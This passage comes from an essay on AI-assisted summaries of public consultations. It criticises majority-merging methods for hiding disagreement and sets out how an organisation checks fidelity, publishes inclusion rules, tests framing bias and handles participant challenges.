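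The method also hides disagreement, a flaw that matters more for consultations. The researchers present it as an alternative to majority voting, but when every verdict is either positive or negative, minimising the total distance gives the majority's verdict on each aspect. If critics split 48 to 46 in favour of a film's plot, the merged verdict is "positive", as it would be if all 94 liked it. The model that writes the summary receives no information about the disagreement. One published example praises a film's performances and visuals and criticises its plot, script and pacing, but doesn't mention any disagreement between critics. GPT-4.1 may have been rewarding that sort of contrast between a film's strengths and weaknesses.

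The researchers read the summaries of 50 films and thought that merging made contested opinions clearer. However, they were judging their own method on films they had chosen because the scores diverged. Film reviews are also simpler than moral arguments, and a list of positive and negative verdicts can't record conditions such as "only if". A department could keep the explicit rule and fix the worst problem by giving the writing model the counts. The model would then receive "seven would accept it, five would not, and one of the seven has a condition" instead of "accept".

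### Who corrects what

The organisation corrects fidelity errors first, because people can fix them without agreeing about values. It checks each claim against the statements before releasing the summary, and again when someone turns the summary into a principle. This step has the most evidence behind it. Claim-by-claim checks work well on short texts, and recent models can do much of the checking, although nobody has shown that the checks are as reliable on thousands of consultation responses.

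The organisation also needs to publish its inclusion rule before it reads the responses, including how it will count conditional answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* and the Habermas Machine show that a project can use an explicit rule for selecting statements. Neither tested whether announcing a rule makes the result fairer. The case for publishing the rule first is mainly logical, since ISED's critics could find missing views but had no agreed rule for deciding whether leaving them out was an error.

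A company needs to disclose and test its framing choices. It can explain why it grouped and named the views as it did, show the counts under at least one other grouping, and run swap tests to see whether its model favors one side. Swap tests have revealed this kind of bias, but they can't show whether readers adjust for a framing once they know about it, so the evidence supports testing more than disclosure.

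Participants should be able to challenge both errors and contestable choices, through separate routes. The Habermas Machine's critique round raised approval, and most participants felt that they had influenced the outcome. These results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors the critiques corrected. Minorities also gained extra weight, which is a reason to recheck a text's balance after people have challenged it.

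Tessler and colleagues worry that participants could misstate their opinions to shift the result. Fidelity challenges are hard to exploit in this way once the statements are in, because the organisation can settle them by checking the original statement. Framing challenges are easier to exploit, since a campaign can organise hundreds of complaints about a heading, so the organisation has to consider the reasons for the complaints as well as their number. Participant 12 could use a fidelity challenge to have "opposed" changed to "supported on a condition", and a framing challenge to ask for a place beside participants 10 and 11. The organisation has to make the first change. It can refuse the second, but it should publish its reason.
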